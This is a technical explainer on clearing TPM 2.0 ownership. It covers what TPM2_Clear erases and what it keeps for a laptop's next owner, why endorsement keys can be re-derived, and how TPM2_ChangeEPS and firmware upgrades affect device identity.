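# TPM ownership clearing: what is erased and what persists for the next owner

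## What is a TPM, and what does it mean to own one?

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small, isolated computing component that keeps cryptographic keys, records what software a machine loaded as it started, and signs reports about both. The rest of the machine can access the TPM's memory only by sending commands and reading the replies. A TPM lets a machine hold secrets that its operating system cannot copy out, and lets a remote computer check which machine it has reached and what that machine is running. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims* notes that Windows 11's system requirements include TPM 2.0, the second generation of the design.

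The Trusted Computing Group, a nonprofit standards body, designed the TPM and describes its architecture in *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019). Three versions have followed, and the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest. The document is called a library because it defines a set of commands and data structures. Separate specifications for PCs, mobile devices, embedded systems and virtualized platforms determine which of these a given product must have, so a particular TPM may lack a command that the library defines.

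The classic TPM is a separate chip with its own processor and flash memory, connected to the motherboard by a slow link. A firmware TPM runs on the machine's main processor in a special mode, using a region of memory that the hardware makes accessible to the processor only in that mode. A virtual TPM is software that provides the same commands to a virtual machine, so its secrets are only as safe as the host that runs it.

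A computer with any of these forms of TPM may start up in an insecure state. The design requires only that the computer report that state accurately, and someone else then decides what to do about it.

### Keys, certificates and attestation

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and hands out the public one. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, or encrypt a message that can be decrypted only with the private key. A key pair gives a device a better identity than a serial number does. An attacker can copy a serial number from flash memory into another machine, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) points out. A private key that never leaves its hardware is much harder to copy, and the device can prove that it has the key by signing a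 fresh challenge.

The signature shows only that the device holds some private key. A certificate is a document, signed by an authority, that connects a public key to facts about its holder, such as that the key belongs to a genuine TPM from a particular manufacturer. A reader who trusts the authority can then trust that connection.

Attestation is the process by which a machine gives an outside verifier signed evidence of its own state. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the next piece before running it, and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM accumulates these measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot simply write a value into a PCR. Short of resetting the register, it can only extend it:

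PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ digest)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. The result depends on every measurement so far and on their order, so a malicious program that loads late in the sequence can add measurements but cannot remove the record of its own loading. The machine also keeps an ordinary log of the measurements, which a verifier can replay to check whether it produces the same PCR value. The TPM can sign its PCR values on request, and the signed report is called a quote.

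Nothing measures the first code to run, which is a weakness in the scheme because the verifier has to trust that code without checking it.

### Four hierarchies and who controls them

A TPM sorts its keys into groups called hierarchies. Three of these persist across restarts, and each has the same set of controls.

The first control is the primary seed, a large random number that the TPM never exports in any form and from which it derives the top-level keys of the hierarchy. The Trusted Computing Group requires a seed to have at least twice as many bits as the security strength of any algorithm on the TPM, so a TPM that implements 256-bit AES encryption needs a 512-bit seed. The second control is an authorization value, in effect a password. It can be accompanied by a policy, a digest that encodes conditions a caller must meet, such as certain PCRs holding certain values. The last control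 is an enable switch, and when it is off, neither the password nor the policy authorizes anything.

An empty authorization value is a valid password that everybody knows, while nobody can satisfy an empty policy, because a real policy digest never has zero length. An administrator who wants to retire the password and rely on the policy alone therefore sets the password to a long random number and doesn't keep a copy.

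| Hierarchy | Who controls it | Seed | Authorization value and policy | Enable switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | Platform firmware | Platform primary seed (PPS) | Empty at each boot, until the firmware sets them | On at every power-up |
| Storage | TPM owner | Storage primary seed (SPS) | Last across restarts | On at each boot |
| Endorsement | Privacy administrator | Endorsement primary seed (EPS) | Last across restarts | On at each boot |
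| Null | Nobody | New random value at every TPM reset | Always empty | Always on |

Platform firmware, known on PCs as the BIOS or UEFI, is the manufacturer's code that boots the machine. It has the most control of the three parties. It can turn off the other hierarchies and replace their seeds. Once the storage or endorsement hierarchy is off, only the firmware's authorization or a reboot can turn it back on. The firmware sets a new authorization value at each boot, so it doesn't need to store one, and the operating system should never have access to the value.

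The TPM owner controls the storage hierarchy, which holds everyday keys, and can allocate some of the TPM's permanent memory. The privacy administrator controls the endorsement hierarchy, which holds keys unique to one TPM. This second role exists because several websites or companies that saw the same unique key could combine their logs and track one machine across all of them. Often one person or IT department fills both roles, but the design lets a company divide them.

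Controlling a hierarchy does not by itself let any of the three parties read a user's keys or data.

The null hierarchy is for temporary work. Its seed changes at every TPM reset, and every key beneath it becomes useless at that moment.

### Objects: how the TPM makes them and where it keeps them

An object is a key or a piece of data that belongs to a hierarchy. It has a public part and usually a secret one. The TPM computes a primary object from the hierarchy's seed and a template, which lists the properties the caller wants. The same seed and template produce the same key. The TPM creates an ordinary object from fresh randomness, encrypts its secret part under a parent key, and returns the encrypted bundle to the software that requested it, which typically saves the bundle on disk. If the software loses the bundle, the TPM can't recreate the key.

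The TPM holds a transient object in working memory and drops it at every startup. It holds a persistent object in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, and storing an object there requires authorization from the TPM owner or the platform firmware. Both primary and ordinary keys can be either transient or persistent. A transient primary key can be derived again after a restart. "Persistent" does not mean "permanent". Storing a primary key saves the time needed to compute it again, but whether the TPM can recreate the key depends on the seed.

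Each persistent hierarchy also has a proof, a second secret that the TPM uses to recognise data it protected earlier. If the proof changes, the TPM rejects the old data.

Users and manufacturers can also reserve a piece of non-volatile memory, which the Trusted Computing Group calls an NV index, for their own data, such as a counter or a certificate. An NV index is not an object. The TPM tracks whether the platform firmware or someone else created it, and this determines whether it survives a clear, the command that removes the current TPM owner.

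A few keys and certificates have names of their own:

- The **storage root key** is a primary key in the storage hierarchy. The operating system and applications keep their own keys encrypted beneath it.
- The **endorsement key (EK)** comes from the endorsement seed and identifies one particular TPM. It normally decrypts and does not sign, partly for the privacy reason above. The manufacturer vouches for it in an **EK certificate**.
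- An **attestation key (AK)** signs quotes and similar reports. It is a restricted key, which will sign only data that the TPM produced or checked. An outside authority can certify that an AK lives in a genuine TPM without naming the TPM.
- A **platform certificate** comes from the maker of the whole machine, and ties the TPM to that machine.

Without the restriction on attestation keys, quotes would be worthless, because an attacker with access to the machine could write a false quote, hand it to the TPM as ordinary data and ask for a signature. To prevent this, the TPM begins every report it generates with a fixed four-byte marker, FF 54 43 47 in hexadecimal, whose last three bytes spell "TCG". Before outside data can be signed with an AK, the TPM must hash the data itself and check whether it begins with the marker. If it does, the TPM does not issue the internal ticket required to sign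 with the AK. A verifier, in turn, rejects any supposed quote that lacks the marker.

### Taking ownership

The Trusted Computing Group defines taking ownership of a TPM as setting three authorization values: one for the storage hierarchy (the owner authorization), one for the endorsement hierarchy and one for lockout.

Lockout is the TPM's defence against password guessing. After too many wrong passwords, the TPM blocks further attempts on the keys it protects, and the lockout authorization lifts the block. The designers wanted to stop someone with a stolen laptop from trying password after password to get the disk encryption keys. If the laptop is recovered, its rightful holder can enter the lockout value and use the keys again. The same value also lifts a lockout caused by a legitimate user's typing mistakes, which the TPM cannot distinguish from an attack.

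On a TPM without an owner, all three values are empty, so anyone who can send it commands can set them. In practice, the operating system sets them for the user and manages them afterward, so many people presumably own a TPM without having heard the term.

A TPM does not record who bought the machine, so the party that controls its authorization values may not be the one with legal title. For example, a leasing firm may have title to a thousand laptops while its customer's IT department holds all of their authorization values. Someone who buys a used laptop that the seller never cleared has title but none of the values. The standards body's documents mostly use "Owner" for the party in control, which can be confusing. "TPM owner" is a clearer term for whoever holds the values, with "buyer", "seller" or "holder" used for the people in the sale.

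A TPM owner also has less control than the name suggests, because the platform firmware can deny the operating system access to both the storage and endorsement hierarchies. This leaves the TPM as something like an ordinary software cryptography library.

### A laptop changes hands

Suppose a company sells an old laptop to a stranger. The storage root key in the laptop's TPM protects the key that unlocks the company's encrypted disk and the private key the machine uses to log in to the company's network. The TPM can also produce an endorsement key, which the manufacturer certified before the company bought the laptop.

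The company wants its old keys to be unusable. They are stored as encrypted bundles on the disk and perhaps in a backup, and deleting the files doesn't guarantee that no copy remains. If the storage seed stayed the same, someone with a leftover copy, the laptop and the key's password could load the network key again and pose as a company machine. The buyer also wants the old keys gone, because she cannot know what the company left in the TPM or what it might still do there. The Trusted Computing Group gives both reasons for removing a previous owner's objects. Replacing the storage seed serves both, because it makes every copy of any bundle that depends on the old seed unreadable.

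The endorsement seed is different because the buyer may need it to show her bank or a new employer that the laptop contains a genuine TPM. Her best evidence is the manufacturer's certificate, which covers one specific public key derived from that seed. If the seed were replaced, the TPM could no longer produce that key, and she would lose the ordinary means of proving that the hardware is genuine, even though it still would be. The company would gain little secrecy in return, since the key contains none of its data.

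Network equipment has a similar division. The Trusted Computing Group compares the identity that a manufacturer installs in a device to the serial number plate on its case. The owner can add another identity, which the group compares to a company's asset tag. A seller removes the asset tag but leaves the plate, and the company may have recorded the number on this laptop's plate.

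## What does clearing a TPM erase, and what does it leave?

The company selling its laptop can make its old keys unusable with one command, TPM2_Clear. The command has no options, so a caller cannot remove one key and spare another. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025), which covers the commands in version 184, lists about a dozen effects. The group's earlier reference code (2014), a working program that TPM makers can follow, matches the list on seeds, keys and passwords but differs on a few counters. *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (Trusted Computing Group, 2026) announces version 185, whose main addition is a pair of algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, so the list probably still holds.

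The group also uses the word "clear" for two things that don't remove the TPM owner. Clearing a flag means setting it to zero, and a "clear" startup is an ordinary boot.

### Permission to clear

The TPM first checks that the caller has either the platform authorization, which the firmware sets at each boot, or the lockout authorization. An administrator who has only the owner authorization, which is the storage hierarchy's password, cannot clear the TPM. The defence against password guessing also covers the lockout authorization, according to the change history in the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), so malware cannot keep trying values until one works.

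The TPM then checks a switch named disableClear and rejects the command if the switch is on. Someone with the lockout authorization can turn the switch on but not off, while the firmware can do both. In the copy of the reference code that Android hosts, trying to turn it off with the lockout authorization returns an authorization error. An administrator might turn the switch on to prevent malware that has learned the lockout authorization value from destroying the machine's keys.

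The firmware has to turn this switch off before sending the clear, because the 2014 code rejects the command whenever the switch is on, regardless of which value authorized it. The Trusted Computing Group describes the same two steps and explains that they keep the logic of TPM2_Clear simple. The widely used manual page *tpm2_clearcontrol(1)*, part of a set of Linux command-line programs called tpm2-tools, is slightly wrong on this point. It says the platform authorization always works for a clear.

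### A new storage seed

The reference code starts by overwriting the storage seed with a new value from the TPM's random number generator. The Trusted Computing Group recommends feeding fresh randomness into the generator just before this, presumably because the next owner's storage keys will all depend on the new seed.

This one change does most of the work, because it makes the company's old bundles unreadable wherever they are.

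Clearing a TPM doesn't erase copies of its keys stored elsewhere. The TPM2_Duplicate command encrypts a key for a new parent, which can be in another TPM. If the company used it to move a key to a second machine, the key still works there. A key that software generated outside the TPM and then imported also remains usable if someone kept the original. A virtual TPM's seed is in the host's storage, so a snapshot from before the clear still contains the old seed, and whoever restores the snapshot gets the old keys back.

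Clearing a TPM resets its passwords to empty and replaces its storage seed with one the TPM has never had, but leaves the firmware's own data in place. Microsoft's *TrustedPlatformModule*, a list of Windows commands, describes Clear-Tpm as resetting a TPM to its default state. That description fits the passwords, but a clear doesn't restore the seed the TPM had when it left the factory or reset the firmware's data.

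### Why the endorsement proof changes but the endorsement seed does not

Next, the TPM replaces two of the hierarchy proofs, the secrets with which it recognises data it protected earlier. A ticket shows how a proof works. Suppose software asks the TPM to check a signature on a new policy. If the signature is good, the TPM returns a ticket so that it won't need to repeat the check:

ticket = HMAC(proof, label ‖ digest of the approved policy ‖ name of the signing key)

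HMAC is a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the key, which here is the proof. When the software later presents the ticket, the TPM recomputes the HMAC and compares it with the one in the ticket. With a new proof the values don't match, and the TPM rejects the old ticket.

A clear has to preserve the endorsement seed, or the buyer would lose the certified endorsement key. But the previous owner may have created ordinary keys in the same hierarchy and saved the bundles. If the TPM changed nothing in that hierarchy, those keys would also remain usable.

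Clearing the TPM changes the proof, which the TPM uses to load ordinary keys but not to derive primary keys. A primary key can therefore be recreated with the same key pair after a clear, but its old child keys still won't load.

Clearing also invalidates saved contexts, which are encrypted snapshots of loaded objects that the TPM exports to outside software to free memory. A snapshot of an endorsement primary key taken before the clear no longer works afterward, even though the TPM can derive the same key again.

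TPM makers may generate the proofs at random, as the reference code does, or derive them from the seeds. If a maker derives the endorsement proof, the Trusted Computing Group requires the calculation to use both the storage seed and the endorsement seed, in this pattern:

endorsement proof = HMAC(endorsement seed, HMAC(storage seed, …))

Every clear replaces the storage seed, so including that seed in the calculation guarantees a new proof. If the calculation used only the endorsement seed, the proof would be the same after a clear and the old bundles would load.

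The group's change history dates the change of endorsement proof to revision 128 of the library, but the 2014 code, from revision 116, already makes the change. The written description seems to have been updated later to match the code.

### Passwords, keys and reserved memory

The TPM then turns on the storage and endorsement hierarchies if they were off. It empties the owner, endorsement and lockout authorizations and their policies. The buyer can now take ownership, but so can any other person or program that reaches the TPM first.

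When software authorizes a command with an HMAC, the TPM authenticates its reply the same way. If software uses the lockout authorization to clear the TPM, the TPM computes the reply's HMAC with the new, empty authorization value. A program that checks the reply against the old value will mistakenly conclude that something went wrong.

The TPM also removes all transient and persistent objects in the storage and endorsement hierarchies from its own memory. That includes any stored copy of the endorsement key, so software that needs the key at its usual address must derive it and store it again. Objects in the platform hierarchy stay, and loaded objects in the null hierarchy stay until the next restart.

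The Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library v184* (2026) describes a flaw in the reference code, which removed a loaded object by marking its slot as free without erasing its contents. The contents stayed in working memory until something overwrote them. A one-line correction fills the slot with zeros, and the group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) makes the same correction to the 2019 version. No ordinary command should be able to read a free slot, so an attacker would need a second bug or a physical attack on the chip. Cutting the power would probably remove the leftover data, though the group permits TPMs whose working memory keeps its data without power.

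Finally, the TPM deletes all NV indexes, which are reserved pieces of non-volatile memory, except those that the platform firmware created. The Trusted Computing Group notes that FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, requires a TPM to erase the memory when it deletes an index. A certified TPM therefore shouldn't leave the data behind.

Platform-created indexes can contain the manufacturer's certificates or configuration data, which the next owner may well need. The firmware can create an index that requires a policy for its deletion, and if nobody can satisfy that policy, the index is permanent.

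### Clock, counters and lockout

A TPM has a clock that normally only moves forward. A clear sets it to zero, along with the counts of TPM resets and restarts. It also sets a flag named Safe, which normally means that the TPM has never reported a later time than the current one. After a clear, the flag covers only the period since then.

Clearing a TPM sets its clock back to zero, which could make some expired keys usable again. A policy can limit a key's use to times before a certain clock value. The clear destroys ordinary keys, so their expiry dates no longer matter. But an endorsement primary key's policy is part of its template, so someone who supplies the same template after the clear gets the same key with the same expiry value.

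The TPM also increases a counter that normally records changes to the PCRs. This can end a policy session, which is a temporary exchange in which a caller satisfies a policy's conditions one by one and then uses the result to authorize a command. If one of the conditions involves PCRs, the session ends when the counter changes, even if the condition names no particular PCR. A designer can therefore include such a condition in a policy to ensure that no session from before a clear will work after it.

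The 2014 code doesn't increase this counter, because the group introduced that step later, in revision 131. On the other hand, the code resets a few things that are not on version 184's list:

- the settings for the defence against password guessing
- a counter that the TPM uses when it audits commands
- a counter named clearCount, which in spite of its name counts certain restarts rather than clears

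A buyer can receive a used laptop with its TPM in lockout because the seller's staff mistyped a password or because the battery was dying. Some TPMs count a sudden loss of power as a failed attempt, in case someone cut the power to hide a wrong guess. A clear should end the lockout if the TPM's maker followed the reference code, but the list in version 184 alone doesn't guarantee it.

### What the next owner finds

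The table describes a TPM after a clear and before the next restart. "Re-creatable" means the TPM can produce the same key or data again without a backup.

| State | Erased | Changed | Kept | Re-creatable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage seed | Old value | New random value | No | No |
| Endorsement seed | No | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Platform seed | No | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Storage and endorsement proofs | Old values | New values | No | No |
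| Primary keys, storage hierarchy | Yes | No | No | No, the same template gives a different key |
| Primary keys, endorsement hierarchy | Yes | No | No | Yes, from the same template |
| Ordinary keys in both hierarchies | Copies in the TPM | No | Bundles on disk, now useless | No |
| Platform hierarchy's keys | No | No | Yes | Not needed |
| NV indexes that the firmware created | No | No | Yes | Not needed |
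| All other NV indexes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Owner, endorsement and lockout authorizations and policies | Yes, now empty | No | No | No |
| Platform authorization and policy | No | No | Until the next boot | The firmware sets them again |
| Clock, reset and restart counts | Old values | Set to zero | No | No |
| Password-guessing defence | Old settings | Reset in the 2014 code | No | No |
| PCR values | No | No | Until the next restart | By measuring the same software again |
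| PCR configuration | No | No | Yes | Not needed |
| TPM firmware | No | No | Yes | Not needed |

PCR configuration is the set of hash algorithms for which the TPM maintains registers. Changing it requires platform authorization, so it belongs to the machine rather than to the TPM owner. The table omits the disableClear switch because the switch must be off for a clear to happen and stays off afterward.

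A clear also leaves the TPM's firmware unchanged, including any security flaws. A buyer who wants newer firmware has to install it separately. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that such an upgrade preserve the seeds and the manufacturer's endorsement keys. Preserving the seeds was a requirement before revision 148.

### The same templates before and after

Suppose an administrator creates one primary key in the storage hierarchy and another in the endorsement hierarchy, and keeps both templates. She creates an ordinary key under each and saves the two key bundles to disk. She then clears the TPM and repeats the same commands.

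| Step | Storage hierarchy | Endorsement hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create a primary key | Key A | Key B |
| Create it again from the same template | Key A | Key B |
| Clear the TPM | New seed and proof | Same seed, new proof |
| Create the primary key from the same template | Key C | Key B |
| Load the old ordinary key beneath it | Fails | Fails |

Only the top-level keys differ in outcome. Key C is unrelated to key A because the TPM derived it from a different seed, and a chance match is practically impossible. Key B returns because its seed and template are unchanged. She has to repeat any extra data she supplied with the template, since the TPM also uses it to derive the key.

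In *Relating tpm2_createprimary, Primary Seeds, and tpm2_clear*, a mailing-list discussion, the Linux user John S (2020) reported running the storage half of this experiment on his Infineon TPM. He got the same RSA key when he ran the command for creating a primary key twice, but a completely different key when he cleared the TPM between runs. He had thought that the seeds were permanent, so he could always recover his keys whatever else he erased. Clearing now seemed to him an exceptionally dangerous command.

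Another user, Rowan Moul, replied that a clear resets the seeds. William Roberts, who wrote from an Intel address, correctly replied that only the storage seed changes. But he also concluded that a clear destroys only the storage hierarchy's objects, which is too narrow, because the new endorsement proof makes the endorsement hierarchy's ordinary keys useless too.

The manual that John S had consulted, tpm2-tools' *tpm2_clear(1)*, made the opposite error and overstated what is lost. It warned that all objects under the affected hierarchies are lost, with no exception for endorsement primary keys that anyone can derive again. A later edition, Arch Linux's *tpm2_clear(1)*, mentions "other TPM data" and refers readers to the library specification for details.

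### Who can trigger a clear in practice

The most dependable way to clear a TPM is through the firmware's setup menu. Moul expected most machines to have an option there, and the user doesn't need a TPM password because the firmware supplies the platform authorization. Open-source firmware code hosted by QEMU, a machine emulator, includes a function that clears the TPM using either the platform or the lockout authorization. A manufacturer can also make the TPM require physical presence, some sign that a person is at the machine, before it accepts the platform authorization.

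The operating system normally clears the TPM with the lockout authorization instead. Windows has the Clear-Tpm command, and the Linux tool uses the lockout authorization by default. If nobody has set a lockout value, any program that the operating system allows to send commands to the TPM can clear it. Moul made this point to John S and advised him to set the value if he wanted to rely on recreating the same keys. Setting it carries little risk, because someone who forgets it can still clear the TPM from the firmware menu.

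TPM ownership is a weak defence against theft, because a thief who can open the setup menu can clear a stolen laptop's TPM and take ownership of it without knowing anything about the company. The thief gets a working TPM but not the company's keys. A firmware password would block this route, but the firmware provides that protection without the TPM.

An honest buyer may be unable to become the TPM owner of a laptop she legally owns. This can happen if the seller set a lockout value and can no longer be reached, and the firmware has no menu option for clearing. The buyer cannot supply the platform authorization herself because only the firmware has it.

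### Sealed disk keys

A disk encryption program often stores its key as a sealed data object, a small piece of secret data that the TPM protects the way it protects an ordinary key. The program can require certain PCR values, so that the TPM releases the secret only if the machine has started the expected software. The TPM has to load the object before it can release the secret, and after a clear it can't load it, even if the machine starts exactly as before and the user types the right password.

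The data on the disk is still there but encrypted, and whether anyone can read it depends on what other copies of the key exist. Many encryption programs give the user a recovery key that works without the TPM. A user who never saved it can lose everything on the disk after an accidental clear. The user may not discover the loss until the next restart, because the running operating system already has the disk key in main memory.

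A company selling a laptop can clear the TPM to make the whole disk unreadable in a moment, provided the sealed object was the only way to get the disk key. If recovery keys are in an administrator's files or on a printed sheet, someone could still unlock the disk with them, so the company should also erase the disk or destroy those keys.

### Preparing a TPM for a new owner

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG TPM v2.0 Provisioning Guidance* outlines an official process for provisioning TPMs and for de-provisioning them, which means removing what the last owner set up. It covers TPMs that identify devices, store keys or attest to a machine's software. The effects of the clear command suggest a sensible order of work for the laptop:

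1. The company copies any data it wants to keep and checks that it can read the copy without this TPM. It also asks its certificate authority to revoke the laptop's network certificate, because a clear has no effect on records elsewhere.
2. An administrator creates a primary key in the storage hierarchy from a simple template and writes down its public part.
3. The administrator clears the TPM from the firmware menu. This works even if nobody remembers the lockout value, and the firmware can turn off disableClear first if necessary.
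4. The administrator restarts the machine, which removes any remaining keys in the null hierarchy and starts the PCRs afresh.
5. The administrator creates the primary key again from the same template. If the public part hasn't changed, the storage seed hasn't either, and the clear failed.
6. The administrator lists the remaining NV indexes. Any that are left should be the firmware's, and the company should check that it didn't have its own data put in one of them.

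The buyer should then clear the TPM again. She has no record of the old public key to compare, so she can't easily tell whether the company cleared it. Even if it did, the three authorizations were empty while the laptop was in transit, and anyone who handled it could have set them or left their own keys in the TPM. After clearing it, she or her operating system should set all three authorizations.

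## Why does the endorsement key return after a clear, and when does it not?

Right after the buyer clears her laptop's TPM, the operating system can request the endorsement key and get the same one as before. The TPM computes the key from the endorsement seed and a template, and a clear changes neither.

### From seed to key pair

The calculation has this form:

key pair = Derive(endorsement seed, template)

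Derive is deterministic. It works like a random number generator that starts from the seed and the template instead of from fresh noise, and so it produces the same stream of random-looking bits every time. For an elliptic-curve key, the TPM takes a private number d from the stream and computes the public key:

Q = d · G

Here G is a fixed, published point on the curve. An RSA key needs two large primes, so the TPM tests candidates from the stream in order until it finds them. On every run it rejects the same candidates and stops at the same two primes.

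The template has the same layout as the public part of the finished key. It lists the algorithm, the key's size, what the key may do and any policy for its use. Changing any of these produces an unrelated key. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024), a draft for public review, contains 27 default templates covering three RSA key sizes and four elliptic curves. Some differ only in their policy, so one TPM can have two genuine RSA endorsement keys of the same size.

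Templates aren't secret. In John S's mailing-list thread, William Roberts advised users to assume that an attacker knows theirs. Someone who has the template and the endorsement hierarchy's password can have the TPM derive the key, but she can't calculate the private key herself without the seed.

Since revision 1.38 of the library, the calculation has also taken optional secret data from the caller. The Trusted Computing Group requires that data to be empty for any endorsement key that gets a certificate. Otherwise a later owner would need a secret from the factory to get the key back.

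### Many algorithms and little memory

TPM 1.2 supported only RSA, with a few choices of parameters, so one stored endorsement key was enough. TPM 2.0 supports many algorithms, and a TPM needs a separate endorsement key for each one its users want. The Trusted Computing Group considered having the manufacturer store a key pair for every likely choice, but that would have taken far too much non-volatile memory. The TPM instead stores a seed, which takes a few dozen bytes however many keys the TPM derives from it.

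At the factory, the TPM creates a seed and derives keys from the templates that customers will probably use. The manufacturer signs certificates for the public keys and can then ship the TPM with no endorsement key stored in it. The customer picks a template and derives the key.

The manufacturer may instead generate the seed outside the TPM and inject it to save time. The number of candidates a TPM will try before it finds two primes is unpredictable, which is awkward on a production line. A faster computer can do the search elsewhere if it uses exactly the same algorithm. The manufacturer can also discard seeds that lead to a long search, so that customers don't have to wait for their keys. The TPM's tpmGeneratedEPS flag shows whether it made its own seed. A cautious buyer might care, because an injected seed existed outside the chip, at least briefly.

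Version 185 of the TPM library adds two quantum-resistant algorithms. The Trusted Computing Group announced that this version supports endorsement keys for one of them, ML-KEM. A manufacturer that adopts ML-KEM can derive the new key from a seed, like any other endorsement key, but outside parties have no reason to trust it until someone certifies it.

### Where the certificate is, and what happens if it disappears

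The TPM can't recompute the manufacturer's signature, so the EK certificate has to be stored, usually in an NV index at a standard address that identifies the template to use. In the older range of addresses, for example, 0x01C00002 holds the certificate for a 2048-bit RSA key and 0x01C0000A holds the one for a P-256 key. Software reads the certificate, derives a key from the matching template and checks that its public key matches the one in the certificate. If the manufacturer used its own template, it should normally store that too, in a neighbouring index.

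Memory is short here too, so a manufacturer may keep some certificates outside the TPM.

The Trusted Computing Group recommends marking the certificate's index as created by the platform firmware so that the certificate survives a clear, but it leaves the details to the specifications for each type of machine. If a TPM's maker did not follow this recommendation, a clear would delete the certificate and leave the key intact. The firmware can also switch off access to all of its own indexes, which makes a certificate that is still there look missing.

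Losing the certificate is much less serious than losing the key. The certificate contains no secrets, so any copy is as good as the original, and the manufacturer or the company that previously owned the laptop may have one. If nobody does, the TPM can still derive its genuine key, but the buyer can't prove to a stranger that the key is genuine. She needs a new certificate, and its issuer must be satisfied that the key came from a TPM. The standards body allows certificates to be issued after manufacture but doesn't require anyone to issue them.

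Certificates also expire, typically after five to ten years for a PC, so a laptop with its third owner may have an expired certificate for a key that still works. For servers and network equipment, the recommended expiry date is the last second of the year 9999.

### The single key of TPM 1.2

In TPM 1.2 the endorsement key was an ordinary stored key. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 3 Commands* (2011) defines TPM_CreateEndorsementKeyPair, a command that generates the key from fresh randomness and returns an error if the TPM already has one. Nothing could derive the same key again, so its loss was permanent.

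The same document has two optional commands for a manufacturer that wanted the key to be removable. TPM_CreateRevocableEK creates the key together with a reset password, which either the TPM or the caller can choose. TPM_RevokeTrust erases the key, but only if the key was created as revocable, the caller gives the reset password, and someone is physically at the machine. The command also does everything an owner clear did in TPM 1.2 and deletes some reserved memory that an owner clear leaves in place.

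The Trusted Computing Group explained why the TPM owner's password is unsuitable for authorizing revocation of the endorsement key. Someone with physical access to the laptop can remove the genuine owner, take ownership, and then revoke the key with his own password. The genuine owner can retake ownership afterward, but outside parties may no longer trust the machine because its original endorsement key is gone.

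Manufacturers could give the reset password to the customer, who could keep it, change it or replace the key. They could also set a random password and discard it, leaving an attacker no realistic chance of guessing it. A key that couldn't be revoked was the safest choice against sabotage.

### Replacing the endorsement seed

In TPM 2.0, the command that destroys the endorsement key is TPM2_ChangeEPS, which replaces the endorsement seed with a new random value. It requires platform authorization, as the key has no reset password. The TPM removes every object in the endorsement hierarchy and can never derive the old endorsement keys again. The factory certificates for those keys become useless, and any platform certificate that refers to them is also affected.

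The storage seed doesn't change, so the TPM owner's everyday keys and the sealed disk key still work. A clear does nearly the reverse, so a refurbisher who wants to remove both the old keys and the old identity from a laptop has to use both commands.

The Trusted Computing Group gives two reasons for changing the seed: refurbishment, and a serious flaw in the TPM's firmware that may have exposed the old keys. For routers, servers and other equipment with no individual user, the group wants the seed to be permanent, because the device's identity depends on the endorsement key. To prevent a change, the maker of such a machine can turn off the platform hierarchy, require physical presence for the command that changes the seed, or give the user no way to send it.

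The manual page for tpm2-tools' *tpm2_changeeps* has an example that runs the command without a password on a TPM whose platform authorization is empty. If the platform firmware failed to set that authorization at boot, a privileged program could destroy the laptop's certified identity in one step, and the buyer could not recover it.

It is unclear how many TPMs accept the command. The library leaves the choice to the specification for each type of machine. Roberts told John S that he didn't think he had ever seen a production TPM that supported it. Florian Schreiner of Infineon then replied that the company's TPMs with firmware 7.8x, such as 7.85, support it.

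John S concluded that his own TPM lacked the command after searching its command list and finding nothing. But he searched for "eps" in lower case, and the tool prints the name as TPM2_CC_ChangeEPS, so he would have found nothing even if the command was there. Roberts suggested a search that ignores case, but John S didn't post a second result. Many production chips may well lack the command, but the only evidence for that in this thread is one engineer's recollection.

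### Certifying the new key

After the endorsement seed changes, a certificate authority that receives the new public key from a repair shop can't tell whether the key came from the TPM or from a program that imitates one.

The Trusted Computing Group intended cross-certification as the remedy. Under the platform firmware's control, keys in the platform and endorsement hierarchies can vouch for each other, so that a chain of trust survives the change. In outline, it could go like this:

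1. While the old endorsement key still works, a certificate authority uses it to confirm that a signing key in the platform hierarchy is in the same TPM.
2. The firmware changes the endorsement seed. The platform seed stays as it was, so the platform key still works.
3. The platform key signs a statement that the new endorsement key is in this TPM.
4. The authority checks the statement and certifies the new key.

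Anyone who wants the old endorsement key to vouch for its replacement has to arrange that before changing the seed. Afterward the old key can't vouch for anything, and the manufacturer would need other evidence that the chip is genuine, such as a secret of its own in the chip.

### Firmware upgrades

A firmware upgrade can change the endorsement key even if the seed stays the same, because the key also depends on the Derive function. The library changed this function once, in revision 1.38, when it replaced KDFa with a different generator, so the same seed and template now give a different key.

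The Trusted Computing Group therefore requires that, after such an upgrade, the TPM still produce the manufacturer-certified endorsement keys when given the same templates. This requirement lasts until someone changes the seed. New firmware can presumably meet it by keeping the old function for those templates or by saving the finished keys.

The requirement doesn't cover other primary keys. After such an upgrade, a user who derives her storage root key again may get a different one, in which case the keys she saved under the old one won't load, even though nobody cleared the TPM. An upgrade that doesn't change the seed's length or the function should give the same primary keys in all three persistent hierarchies, but this is only a recommendation.

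Some newer TPMs also offer firmware-limited endorsement keys, which change with every firmware version by design.

### A new board or a new processor

Each TPM has its own endorsement seed, and the certified identity is tied to that seed. If the TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard and a repair shop replaces the board, the laptop gets a different TPM, with its own endorsement key and probably its own certificate. A server that identifies the laptop by its endorsement key will treat it as a new machine, even though the case, screen and disk are the same. The old platform certificate no longer matches the laptop either.

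Whether a firmware TPM keeps its endorsement key after a hardware replacement depends on where its maker put the secrets. The TPM's saved data is often in flash memory on the board, encrypted with a secret inside the processor. A new processor can't decrypt that data, so the TPM starts without a usable endorsement seed and creates a new one. The laptop then has an endorsement key that nobody has certified, unless the processor's maker arranged for it. Any certificate left in the board's flash memory belongs to a key that the new processor can't derive. If the secret is in another chip on the board, the endorsement key should survive a processor replacement, but replacing the board changes it.

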